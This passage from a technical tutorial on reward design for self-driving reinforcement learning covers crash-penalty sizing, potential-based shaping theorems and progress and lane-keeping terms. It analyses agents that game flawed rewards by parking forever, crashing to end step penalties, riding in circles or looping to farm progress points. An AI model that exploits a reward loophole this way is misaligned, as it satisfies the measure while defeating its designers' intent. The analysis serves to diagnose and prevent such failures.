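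A lenient penalty also affects cars that never park. Suppose a car at Isele's junction can either go now, with some risk of a crash, or wait three seconds for a clear gap. Waiting takes 15 steps and lowers the return by 0.15 points, while crashing instead of arriving lowers it by 11. Going now therefore has the higher return if the risk of a crash is below 0.15 / 11, or about 1.4%, so the best policy under this reward could crash up to about once in 73 crossings to save three seconds each time.

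### Choosing the penalty from a crash rate

A designer can also run the calculation backwards, starting from an acceptable crash rate. For Isele's junction, the penalty P that makes driving and parking equal is

P = 0.9 + 1.8 × p/(1 − p).

A successful crossing earns a total reward 1.8 higher than parking does. A car that crashes after 10 steps avoids 0.9 in step penalties compared with one that stands still for 100.

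| Crash penalty | Success rate above which driving returns more than parking | Distance per collision at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 11 m |
| 10 (published value) | 83.5% | 0.11 km |
| 100 | 98.2% | 1.1 km |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 11 km |
| 180,000 | 99.999% | 2,000 km |

The penalty would have to be 18,000 times the published one to match the estimate for the drunk teenager. Saving three seconds would then justify a crash risk of less than one in a million.

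### When standing still pays best

The same table shows why designers hesitate to use large penalties. Suppose an untrained car gets across the junction in 5 attempts out of 100. With a penalty of 10, its attempts return about −9.6 on average and parking returns −1, so the easiest way to improve is to park. With a penalty of 1, driving and parking return almost the same, so a small improvement makes driving the better choice. With a penalty of 180,000, parking returns more than driving unless the car drives almost perfectly, and it gets no practice at driving while parked.

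In these cases parking is at most a local optimum, because a car that always crosses safely gets 0.8. But under a collision-only reward such as TIRL-SAC's, no policy can do better than parking.

In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained two agents in CARLA with a reward of this kind. The cars averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered 5 and 15 metres per episode, and never completed a route. Making the penalty a thousand times smaller would leave the policies ranked in the same order, with staying parked at the top, so these results don't show that the penalty was too heavy.

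LORD, another agent in the same study, uses a vision-language model to penalise undesirable scenes and offers no reward for good driving. Its cars averaged 0.17 km/h and completed no routes. LORD-Speed, a variant that also takes speed into account, averaged 18.9 km/h and reached the destination without a collision in 67% of its episodes. The average speed at impact also rose, from 0.02 to 2.8 km/h. A penalty for bad outcomes therefore needs to be paired with a reward for driving, and the balance between the two determines how the car behaves.

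Wasif and colleagues saw the same collapse in their agent. Its reward includes a term that, like DriveVLM-RL's, multiplies scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability. Without this term, the car averaged 0.58 km/h instead of 19.4 km/h, and its success rate fell from 97% to zero. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, but the differences are large.

### Starting lenient and raising the penalty

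Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to their own test. If the reward function requires human-level safety, a car that does not yet drive well enough to be on the road may correctly learn to stay parked, and so never improve. On this view, a lenient penalty is useful because it lets the car gather experience.

They reply that how lenient the penalty should be depends on how well the car currently drives. At Isele's junction, a penalty of 10 keeps a car that still drives badly from moving, but is far too weak for one that already succeeds 99% of the time. The penalty would therefore have to grow as the car improved. The true reward should not change like this, because crashes are no more acceptable to the designer when the car drives worse.

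One recommendation is to fix the true crash penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads and treat any leniency early in training as temporary reward shaping. The shaping cancels most of the penalty at first, then shrinks until the full penalty applies. From then on, the car trains on the true reward alone, so the shaping no longer affects which policy is best.

The formula for Isele's junction gives an idea of the schedule. Driving returns more than parking as long as the penalty stays below:

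- 2.7 for a car that succeeds half the time
- 17 at a success rate of 90%
- 179 at 99%
- about 1,800 at 99.9%

If the penalty rises faster than the car's driving improves, parking earns a higher reward than driving, and the car may stop driving. Some algorithms therefore adjust the penalty automatically according to the measured crash rate.

Even a well-timed schedule has a statistical problem towards the end, when the penalty is large and crashes are rare. With a penalty of 180,000 and one crash in 100,000 crossings, crashes subtract an average of 1.8 points per crossing, more than the goal reward adds. But a mini-batch of 1,024 steps contains only about 50 crossings, so roughly one mini-batch in 2,000 would include a crash. The agent would go for long periods without a penalty and then receive an enormous one. At that crash rate, a training run of 300 million steps, the length that Jaeger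 and colleagues used for CaRL, would contain about 150 crashes.

Knox and colleagues did not test their proposal. They leave to future work a demonstration that agents can learn from a reward function that passes their checks. Their argument that leniency should be temporary is sound, but it is still unknown whether raising the crash penalty gradually would get a car from its first attempts to human-level safety.

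They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. *REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for parking. Whenever a conventional planner could find a path into the space, the network learned to copy the planner's actions, and this help was gradually phased out over 8,000 rounds of training. The trained car parked successfully in 83.5% of simulated attempts in standard spaces. A car trained without this hybrid stage never succeeded, and it ran out of time in 88.5% of attempts. It kept moving, however, changing gear about 60 times per attempt. The result supports starting from a competent policy, but it does not show that the crash penalty caused the second car's failures.

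### When a finite penalty is enough

In theory, a large enough crash penalty makes the best policy avoid every avoidable crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) gives a formula for a sufficient size. It makes the penalty large enough that the best return for a car that can no longer avoid crashing is lower than the worst return for a car that stays safe.

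A car is doomed when no sequence of actions can prevent a crash, for example because it is too close to a wall to brake. Suppose that a doomed car always crashes within H steps, that every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that the car loses C points at every step after the crash, for ever. At best, it earns r_max at each of the H steps before the crash, so its return is at most

[r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − γᴴ × C] / (1 − γ).

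A car that stays safe for ever earns at least r_min / (1 − γ). This is the larger of the two if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

Losing C points at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C / (1 − γ) at the moment of the crash.

For example, a car might make ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99 and earn between 0 and 1 point per step. If it can be doomed for at most two seconds before impact, then H = 20 and γᴴ = 0.82. The formula requires C to be above 0.22, which is equivalent to a single penalty above about 22 points. The penalty must be this large because the doomed car can earn up to 18.2 discounted points in its last two seconds, and a penalty of 22.3 points 20 steps later is worth 18.2 when the car makes the fatal choice.

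The required penalty depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Reward per step | Time from doomed to crash | Sufficient single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 seconds | 22 |
| 0 to 1 | 10 seconds | 173 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 seconds | 145 |

The penalty must be larger when there is a longer delay before impact, because discounting shrinks it more. It must also be larger when step rewards are negative, because a safe car might lose a point at every step forever, and crashing has to be worse than that. Otherwise, the agent can again do better by crashing to escape the negative step rewards. The formula shows how large a penalty would prevent this.

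*Safe Value Functions* (2021), by Massiani and colleagues, concludes more generally that for any system that meets its conditions, some finite penalty is sufficient, and so is every larger one. Raising the penalty further does not change which safe policy is best, because a car that never crashes never incurs it.

These results describe the best policy, which training may never find. The argument also assumes that actions have predictable outcomes, that the designer can put a limit on H, and that the car starts in a state from which it can stay safe forever.

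### Putting a price on unavoidable risk

Outcomes in real traffic are not fully predictable. Another driver may run a red light, or a child may step out from behind a van. Even an excellent driver therefore has a small chance of crashing on every trip, and can bring the risk close to zero only by staying parked.

Suppose the best driver crashes once in 10,000 crossings of Isele's junction. Driving then earns a higher return than parking only if the penalty is below about 18,000. Above that, the best policy is to stay parked for ever. This policy is consistent with the theorems because it avoids every crash, but it makes the car useless. The result that a larger penalty does no harm therefore doesn't hold when even the best driver sometimes crashes.

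If another vehicle could also hit the parked car, no policy would be completely safe, so the guarantee would have no avoidable failure to rule out. As the penalty grew, the reward function would rank policies more and more by crash risk, with almost no weight on whether they made progress.

When some risk is unavoidable, the penalty determines how much time or progress the car should give up for a small reduction in the chance of a crash, so a designer has to choose a number instead of simply making it very large. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money. Government agencies already do this for deaths when they weigh the cost of safety measures, and the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip is worth $20, one death offsets the value of 580,000 trips. Injuries, damage and delays would need prices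 as well, and Knox and colleagues leave the complete reward function for others to design.

### Penalties that depend on the crash

A fixed penalty is the same for a scratched bumper and a high-speed impact. It also gives the car no reason to brake once a collision is certain. In the roundabout task, braking at that point would lower the return, because speed earns points until impact.

LeTS-Drive avoids this by making the penalty depend on the speed v at impact, in metres per second:

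penalty = 1,000 × (v² + 0.5).

Squaring the speed matches the physics, since a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed. The penalty is 500 points for contact at almost zero speed and 100,500 for an impact at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Braking from 10 to 5 metres per second before an unavoidable crash reduces the penalty by 75,000 points. Without the constant 0.5, the car could push slowly through a crowd with almost no penalty.

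With a graded penalty, the indifference point also depends on the type of crash. The 1.02 km per collision for LeTS-Drive assumes an impact at the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second. For contact at almost zero speed, the crash return is about −515.71, and the accepted distance falls to 0.2 km. The obstacles include pedestrians, but the penalty is the same for touching a person as for touching a wall. The 2018 CARLA reward in the first table instead bases the penalty on what the car hits, with 100 points for a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for a tree or pole.

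In REAP, the parking system, each action describes the car's path for the next half second, and the penalty grows with the share of that path predicted to be in collision. This helps the car learn which of two bad actions is worse. But the share depends more on how early the collision begins than on how hard the impact would be, so a fast car that would hit a pillar at the end of its path gets a small penalty. That matters less in a car park, where speeds are low.

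A second term penalises the car for getting too close to an obstacle. It gives the smallest gap around the car, D metres, a score of √D, capped at 1. If the score falls during an action, the car loses that many points. It loses 0.05 points when the gap shrinks from 1 metre to 0.9, but 0.32 when the gap shrinks from 0.1 metres to contact. The car doesn't regain points by moving away, so if it reverses out of a tight space and tries again, it loses points again.

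Li and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured the results in standard parking spaces:

| Reward | Collisions | Successful parking |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 11.5% | 83.5% |
| Without the predicted-collision penalty | 15.0% | 77.0% |
| Without the clearance term | 16.5% | 73.5% |

The differences are in the expected direction but small. If each test used 200 attempts, as the main comparison did, there were 23, 30 and 33 collisions, and chance could explain much of the gap. The experiment also did not compare the graded penalty with a fixed one. On a real car, 17 of 100 parking attempts ended in a collision, so the two terms alone did not make the system safe.

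Penalties are harder to apply when the agent learns only from recorded drives, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. The car cannot find out that a manoeuvre causes a crash by trying it, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few collisions. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) train a driving policy this way. Their algorithm scores a whole segment of driving by adding its discounted rewards to the estimated value of what follows. It may give a high score to pulling out in front of another car because no recording shows how badly that would have ended.

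ICDP adds a penalty for manoeuvres that do not fit the recorded behaviour of the surrounding traffic. It estimates how likely that behaviour would be if the driver took the recorded path, and how likely it would be if the driver took the policy's proposed path. The penalty depends on the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods. If the other cars' movements are 100 times less likely with the proposed path, the logarithm is 4.6, and ICDP penalises the policy for any amount above a set tolerance. For example, drivers in the data may often pull out, but only when the approaching car slows down. If the approaching car in this recording kept its speed, ICDP penalises pulling out.

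On a set of difficult nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic, ICDP scored 72.9, compared with 70.1 for offline training without its safeguards. When traffic only replayed its recorded movements, ICDP scored slightly lower than that baseline, 78.3 against 78.8. Selim and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty and got the best results from a moderate value.

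## Rewards for progress, and when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer who cares only about arrival could reward the car only for reaching the goal, but an untrained car almost never gets there. Designers can also reward progress along the way, though a badly designed progress reward can produce a car that never arrives. A theorem from 1999 describes a form of progress reward that leaves the best policy unchanged.

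### Why a lone goal bonus is hard to learn from

If a route has 20 junctions with two exits each, and a wrong turn sends the car back to the start, a car that picks exits at random completes the route about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). With ten junctions it would succeed once in 1,024. Until the first success every attempt returns zero, so the rewards give Q-learning and PPO no information about which exit is better. Raising the goal bonus doesn't help, because the car has never received it.

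Mountain car, a standard test problem, has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A car with a weak engine must get from a valley to the top of the right-hand hill. It can't climb the slope directly, so it has to back up the left-hand hill and use the descent to gain speed. The usual reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. In Gymnasium's version an attempt stops after 200 steps, so every failed attempt totals −200, whether the car almost reached the top or never left the valley floor.

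Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons showed in 1996 that how a designer writes such a reward can matter a great deal. They compared two versions using Q-learning with all estimates starting at zero. The goal-reward version gives 1 point at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The estimates stay at zero and the agent wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. The action-penalty version subtracts 1 point per action until the agent reaches the goal. An action's estimate drops below zero once the agent tries it, so untried actions look better and the agent tries them in turn.

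They proved that when actions are predictable, the number of steps to the goal under the action penalty grows no faster than the number of states times the total number of actions. On the 20-junction route, that product is about 800, whereas random driving takes about two million decisions on average.

The proof assumes that only reaching the goal ends the episode and that the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every action in every state. Neither assumption holds for most driving agents. A car that can crash may learn to do so because crashing ends the penalties, and a neural network that takes camera images as input never receives exactly the same state twice. With a reward for progress, the car can start learning from its first attempt.

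### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Newer algorithms can train a single agent to balance and steer to a target without this kind of extra reward.

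An invented example shows how circling can earn more than riding to the goal. The bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, half of each lap brings it 60 metres closer and the other half takes it 60 metres back, so it earns 60 points per 188-metre lap. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points in total. Without discounting, circling passes that total during the 17th lap, after about 3.1 kilometres, and continues to earn points.

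Discounting makes circling less attractive, because circling earns points at only about a third of the rate of riding straight. If the bicycle moves one metre per step, γ would have to be above roughly 0.9996 for circling to be the best policy. With a lower γ, circling may still be a local optimum for a bicycle that can't yet ride straight.

Klassen's slides contain a smaller loop that is easy to check by hand. Four positions are in a row, with the goal beyond the last. The agent loses 1 point for every move between positions and gets 100 for the final move into the goal, with no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal.

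| Movement | No hint | +3 for moving forward | +3 forward, −3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the one-sided hint, the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back, so it can always raise its return by arriving later. Subtracting 3 points for each move back means the loop loses 2 points, as it did before the hint was added. Riding straight to the goal still earns the extra 9 points, so the agent is still rewarded for progress.

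### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. In the last column of the table the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The shaping reward for each step is

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

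The theorem states that the policies that are best with this extra reward are exactly those that are best without it.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards over an episode. Write s₀ for the starting state, s₁ for the next, and so on. The first two steps contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The two terms containing Φ(s₁) cancel. A third step cancels the term containing Φ(s₂), and this continues to the end of the episode. After N steps,

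shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) changes every policy's return by the same amount. The other term is zero if Φ is zero wherever an episode ends. In a task that never ends, this term approaches zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

Because every policy's expected return changes by the same constant, the ranking of policies stays the same, and so do the gaps between them. A policy within 2 points of the best under the shaped reward is therefore also within 2 points of the best under the true reward. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

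Ng and colleagues also proved that for any shaping reward without this form, there is some task in which adding it makes a worse policy the best one. The same reward may be harmless in other tasks. For example, a bonus for good lane position that can never total more than 50 points will not change the best policy if that policy already leads every other by more than 50. But this margin is specific to the task, so the designer has to check it again after changing the roads, the weights or the time limit.

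Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that earlier proofs of the converse used specially built tasks. A designer who knows exactly how actions lead to new states can find other rewards to add that leave the best policy unchanged. In a task that never ends, one example is a reward whose expected value is the same for every action in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Potential-based shaping has the practical advantage of working even when the designer doesn't know how actions lead to new states.

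### Shaping as a first guess

For Q-learning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the starting Q-values. Wiewiora proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) by comparing two learners. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with all its Q-values at, for example, zero. The second receives only the true reward, but its Q-values for each state s start higher by the potential Φ(s).

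Suppose both take the same step from s to s′ and receive a true reward of r. With Q for the first learner's estimates, its error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, any action) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's estimates are Q + Φ, so its error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, any action) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are the same terms in a different order, so both learners make the same correction and the gap between their estimates remains Φ. The potential is the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions the same way. They behave identically under any rule for choosing actions that depends only on the differences between estimates, such as usually taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

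This explains why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Starting estimates affect how quickly Q-learning finds good values, but not the values it reaches with enough practice. It also explains why the action penalty works in mountain car, where every real return is negative and starting estimates of zero are therefore optimistic.

According to Knox and colleagues, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook recommends putting advice about good behaviour into the initial policy or the initial value function instead of the reward. This is easy when the value estimates are stored in a table. There is no direct way to set a neural network's starting value for each stretch of road, so shaping is often a more convenient way to supply the same advice. Wiewiora's proof doesn't cover PPO. The cancelling sum applies to any algorithm, but it shows only that shaping preserves the ranking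 of policies.

The ideal potential Φ would be the true value of every state under the best policy. Klassen notes that the best policy would then have a shaped value of zero everywhere. At each step, the best action would have an expected shaped reward of zero and any worse action a negative one, so the car could choose correctly by considering only the next reward. Nobody knows this function in advance, but it suggests that a useful potential should approximate the return still to come.

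### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, a condition that is easy to miss. If Φ is minus the number of metres remaining on a 100-metre route, the potential rises from −100 at the start to 0 at the goal. Without discounting, a car that crashes halfway, where the potential is −50, collects 50 points of shaping reward, while a parked car collects none. If the true reward contains only a goal bonus and a crash penalty of less than 50 points, crashing halfway returns more than staying parked.

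Grześ removes the distortion by setting the potential to zero at the last state of every episode, whatever ended it. The next table gives the total shaping reward with and without this correction, and for a second potential that counts the metres covered.

| Outcome | Either potential, no correction | Minus metres remaining, zero at every ending | Metres covered, zero at every ending |
|---|---|---|---|
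| Arrives | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Crashes after 50 m | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Parks until time runs out | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the middle column, the car receives 50 points when it crashes, because its potential rises from −50 to 0. But all outcomes now have the same total, so crashing is no better than any other outcome.

Withholding the shaping reward on the final step, a remedy Grześ had proposed earlier, doesn't work, because the car that crashes halfway has already collected almost all of its 50 points. Grześ also shows how badly the best policy can change without the correction. In his example, one exit gives a true reward of 100 points and has a potential of 10, while another gives no true reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, entering the good exit earns 100 + 10γ and entering the worthless one earns 1,000γ, so the best policy takes the worthless exit whenever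 γ is above about 0.1.

Without discounting, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential at the end of an episode is the same for every ending. With discounting, that potential must be zero, because its contribution to the return, γᴺΦ, depends on when the episode ends. A positive constant would give the car a reason to finish early, if necessary by crashing.

Time limits need the same correction if the algorithm treats them as real endings. The state where time runs out gets a potential of zero for that episode, but keeps its usual potential when the car passes through it in another. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the last state should keep its usual potential Φ even at the cutoff, because shaping has already lowered the estimated value of that state by Φ and the two terms cancel.

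The potential assigned to endings also matters when several agents learn together, as in self-play. Grześ describes a two-step game in which two agents can reach outcomes worth 10, 9 or −10. In the original game, the agents would not settle on −10, because the first agent could get 9 by changing its opening move. Giving the −10 ending a large enough potential makes it a stable choice for both agents. Setting the potential to zero at every ending prevents this too.

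The rewards in the last two columns of the table rank policies identically, but they can affect learning differently. By Wiewiora's result, using the first potential is like starting with an estimate of −50 for every action at the halfway point. If the car crashes there and loses 1 point, it learns an estimate of about −1 for crashing, which is much higher than the −50 for driving on. It may therefore crash repeatedly before it learns that driving on is better. Counting metres covered gives driving on a starting estimate of +50, so driving on still has the higher estimate after the first crash.

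### The 2017 CARLA reward

Under the 2017 CARLA reward, which gives one point per metre and a negligible collision penalty, a car that crashes keeps the progress points it has already earned. On a one-kilometre route, where progress accounts for almost all of the return, a car would earn 1,000 progress points if it arrived, 500 if it crashed halfway and none if it stayed parked.

Viewed as shaping, the progress term uses the same uncorrected potential as the 100-metre example, on a longer route. If the potential were set to zero at every ending, all three cars would get 1,000 points from the term. Their total rewards would then be almost equal, because the reward has no goal bonus and hardly any collision penalty, so it would no longer favour arriving.

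It makes more sense to read progress here as part of the true reward. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination among the outcomes that a driving reward should measure, and they classify only the term for staying out of the opposite lane as shaping. On this reading, Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to the progress term, and the problem is that the collision penalty is too small. To make crashing halfway along the route worse than staying parked, the penalty would have to exceed 500 points on a one-kilometre route and 5,000 on a ten-kilometre one.

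A designer can avoid this dependence on route length by rewarding arrival and using progress only as a potential-based shaping term. Suppose the true reward is 1,000 points at the goal and −P for a crash, and the shaping potential is the number of metres covered, set to zero whenever an episode ends. Without discounting, the total return is 1,000 for arriving, 0 for parking and −P for crashing, wherever the crash happens. The car still receives a point for each metre as it drives, but it loses those points when the episode ends, including in a crash.

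Driving rewards in 2026 still give points directly for distance. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a car in MetaDrive with 1 point per metre along the lane, a penalty of 40 for crashing or leaving the road, and small terms for speed and lane position. The penalty is far heavier than in the 2017 reward, but if we count only progress and the penalty, without discounting, a car that crashes after more than 40 metres still gets a higher return than one that never moves.

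### Paying only for forward progress

Designers sometimes reward progress but give zero reward when the car goes the wrong way, perhaps to avoid penalising an untrained car. This has the same flaw as the bicycle's reward. At one point per metre, a car that drives 50 metres forward, turns round and drives back gains 50 points, and it can repeat the trip to gain more.

The MetaDrive reward just described multiplies its progress term by an indicator of whether the car is travelling in the correct direction. As written, the formula neither rewards nor penalises driving back the wrong way, so the same loop is possible: the car can drive back and earn the progress reward again. This may not increase its total reward in practice, because turning round takes the car away from the lane centre, which loses it points, and could take it off the road, which carries a penalty of 40.

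Subtracting points for distance lost stops the car from earning points repeatedly on the same stretch of road, and so does rewarding only new ground. In the second method, the simulator records the furthest point the car has reached and gives points only when the car passes it, so the total can't exceed one point per metre of the route. The agent should then observe this record, because the same metre of road earns a point on the first pass and nothing on the second.

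Leaving γ out of the shaping formula creates a smaller loophole. Suppose a car moves one metre per step with γ = 0.99, earning 1 point for each metre forward and losing 1 for each metre back. Driving 50 metres out earns 39.5 discounted points. Driving back loses only 23.9, because those steps come later and are discounted more, so the car returns to its starting point with a net gain of 15.6 points. If the reward were γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), with a potential of zero at the starting point, the discounted total for the round trip would be zero.

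At γ = 0.997, the value in the MetaDrive study, the net gain from the same trip falls to about 6.5 points. Driving straight on gives a higher return, so this gain alone is unlikely to make a car circle on an open road. It can make circling the better choice where the way ahead is blocked or risky. If progress is part of the true reward, leaving out γ is not an error, and discounting favours early progress.

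### Straight-line distance and walls

Many navigation tasks measure progress by the straight-line distance to the goal, because the simulator can calculate it from two positions. This measure works in an open field, but on a road network or inside a building, the route to the goal may first lead away from it.

For example, a car might be in a dead end with the goal 10 metres ahead, behind a wall. To get there, it has to reverse 40 metres to the entrance, then drive 15 metres sideways, 50 forward and 15 back across, which is 120 metres in total. The straight-line distance to the goal first grows from 10 to more than 50 metres. If the potential is minus that distance and there is no discounting, the car loses over 40 points before it starts to regain them.

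The theorem still holds, so driving round the wall remains the best policy if endings are treated correctly and there is a goal bonus. But the car must first back away from the wall, and it loses points at every step of that stretch. PPO therefore makes reversing less likely, and an untrained car stays beside the wall. *Keeping Your Distance* (NeurIPS 2019) reports that simple distance-to-goal shaping often fails in this way because learning gets stuck in local optima. Its remedy is a second distance-based reward, calculated from pairs of attempts.

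In the dead end, a potential based on route distance rewards the right moves. It starts at −120 and rises by 1 for every metre driven in the right direction, including in reverse. A designer with a map can compute the shortest path from every point once, before training. If the true reward is a penalty of 1 per metre driven, this potential equals the value of the best policy on an empty road.

Even a potential based on the correct path length can mislead an agent if it ignores how the vehicle moves. In mountain car, the road to the summit is short and unobstructed, but the car has to back away from the summit to build up speed, so a potential based on distance discourages the manoeuvre that solves the task. A potential based on the car's total energy (the energy from its height plus the energy of its motion) rewards each swing that takes the car higher.

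### What shaping does to learning speed

Ng and colleagues tested their method on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1 point and went in the chosen direction 80% of the time, and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the remaining cost as the number of cells to the goal, counted along rows and columns, divided by 0.8. On a 10 × 10 grid the start is 18 cells from the goal, which gives a potential of −22.5. The agent learned faster with this potential than without it. A potential half that size also helped, so an estimate with the right general shape can be useful even when its scale is wrong.

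In a second experiment the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. One potential assumed that the five stages were equally long. With n stages complete and an estimated t steps for the whole journey, it was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5.

For t = 40, the potential is −36 at the start, −20 after two flags and −4 after four. The half in the formula comes from assuming that the agent is, on average, midway through its current stage. A designer of rewards for a driving agent can do the same with checkpoints on a route.

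These tasks had no discounting. With discounting, the correct formula gives odd-looking rewards. Take γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to minus the metres remaining. At 100 metres from the goal, the next step earns:

- 1.99 points for moving a metre closer
- 1.00 for standing still
- 0.01 for moving a metre away

All three rewards are positive, and the reward for standing still is larger the further the car is from the goal. The theorem still holds, because a car that parks there forever and one that drives to the goal both collect a discounted total of 100 points from shaping. But an agent whose value estimates are still poor may wait because doing so earns points immediately. Measuring metres covered instead changes the three rewards at the starting line to 0.99, 0 and −0.99, which guide the agent much more clearly. One weakness of this version is that a car that stops after 90 metres loses 0.9 points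 per step.

The scale of the potential also affects learning. If the potential changes by thousands of points while the goal bonus is 10, the agent must learn very precise estimates before it can detect differences in the true reward. With changes of only a thousandth of a point, the hints are too small to distinguish from the noise of early training.

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) analyses an algorithm that adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The algorithm uses a hint, in the form of an approximate value function, to scale this bonus and to limit how much it overestimates the value of unpromising states. The paper proves that good hints reduce the experience required, and that the saving is large when they rule out much of the state space. The result depends on this way of using hints, so it doesn't guarantee that adding a shaping term to PPO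 will speed up a driving agent's learning.

Published driving studies rarely use these guarantees. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight used shaping. Only two of those eight acknowledged using it, and none discussed whether it preserved the best policy. A shaping reward may help the car improve quickly while lowering the best performance it can eventually reach, so a team that looks only at training speed can miss the damage.

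## Rewards for how to drive: lane position, speed and heading

Progress rewards measure how far the car has got. Many driving rewards also give points for how it drives, such as staying near the middle of the lane, holding a set speed or pointing along the road. Delavari and colleagues also found rewards for keeping a safe time gap to the car ahead, and penalties for jittery steering. These habits are usually part of good driving, but a car can stay perfectly centred in its lane on the wrong road, and a good driver will leave the lane centre to pass a parked van.

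Designers include terms for lane position, speed and heading because they give the agent feedback at every step. Suppose a car two metres from the edge of the road drifts towards it by 10 centimetres a step. If the only consequence is that the episode ends when the car leaves the road, the agent gets no feedback for 20 steps, and the learning algorithm then has to determine which steering actions caused the exit. With a penalty of half a point per metre from the lane centre, the penalty grows by 0.05 points with each step of the drift, so bad steering lowers the reward immediately.

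The car collects or loses these points for as long as it stays in a given position, so they can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to do this, but the guarantee covers only rewards that depend on changes of state.

### Four rewards for a rally car

In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to drive in World Rally Championship 6, a racing game with realistic physics. The agent received the car's speed and a small image of the road ahead, and chose among 32 combinations of steering, throttle, brake and handbrake. The game gives a score only at the end of a track, so they calculated a reward for every frame.

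They started from a reward that Mnih and colleagues had used in an earlier racing simulator. It equals the car's speed along the road, v cos α, where v is the car's speed and α is the angle between its heading and the road. Without discounting, the total reward measures how far the car has driven along the track. But cars trained this way slid along the guard rail. The rail runs parallel to the road, so a sliding car still has the right heading.

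Jaritz and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on d, the distance from the middle of the road. They tried three versions, where w is the width of the road:

- centre penalty: v(cos α − d)
- margin: v(cos α − max(d − 0.5w, 0))
- sigmoid: v(cos α − 1 / (1 + e^(−4(|d| − 0.5w))))

The next table applies the formulas to a car travelling at 20 metres per second parallel to a road 6 metres wide. Distances are in metres.

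| Reward | In the middle | 1 m off | 2.5 m off | 4 m off (outside the road) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed along the road | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Centre penalty | 20 | 0 | −30 | −60 |
| Margin | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 20 | 20 | 17.6 | 0.4 |

Only the centre penalty specifies where on the road the car should drive. The other two barely constrain its position until it nears the edge.

On a single track, cars trained with Mnih and colleagues' reward hit the scenery 9.2 times per kilometre at an average of 106.3 km/h. With the centre penalty, they hit it 2.3 times per kilometre at 91.4 km/h. The margin and sigmoid rewards also reduced hits substantially, so much of the benefit seems to come from keeping cars away from the edge of the road, which doesn't require holding them to the exact middle. The margin reward did worst of the three. Jaritz and colleagues suggest that its flat stretch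 makes it harder to optimise, since a car inside the margin gets no signal about which way to steer.

They then trained on three tracks with the centre penalty. The cars learned to take hairpin bends and to drift with the handbrake, but they stayed in the middle of the track, whereas a racing driver cuts to the inside of a turn. The formula discourages cutting because a car 0.3 metres from the middle has to go 43% faster to earn the same reward per step, and a car more than a metre away loses points at any speed.

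Jaritz and colleagues also blame the network's lack of anticipation. The discount factor may have contributed to this. Knox and colleagues give it as 0.99 with steps of 33 milliseconds, so speed gained five seconds later, on the way out of a bend, is discounted to 22% of its value. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. One way to separate them would be to check whether cars take the inside line when trained with the margin reward, which doesn't penalise cutting a corner within the road.

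### The Roach reward, term by term

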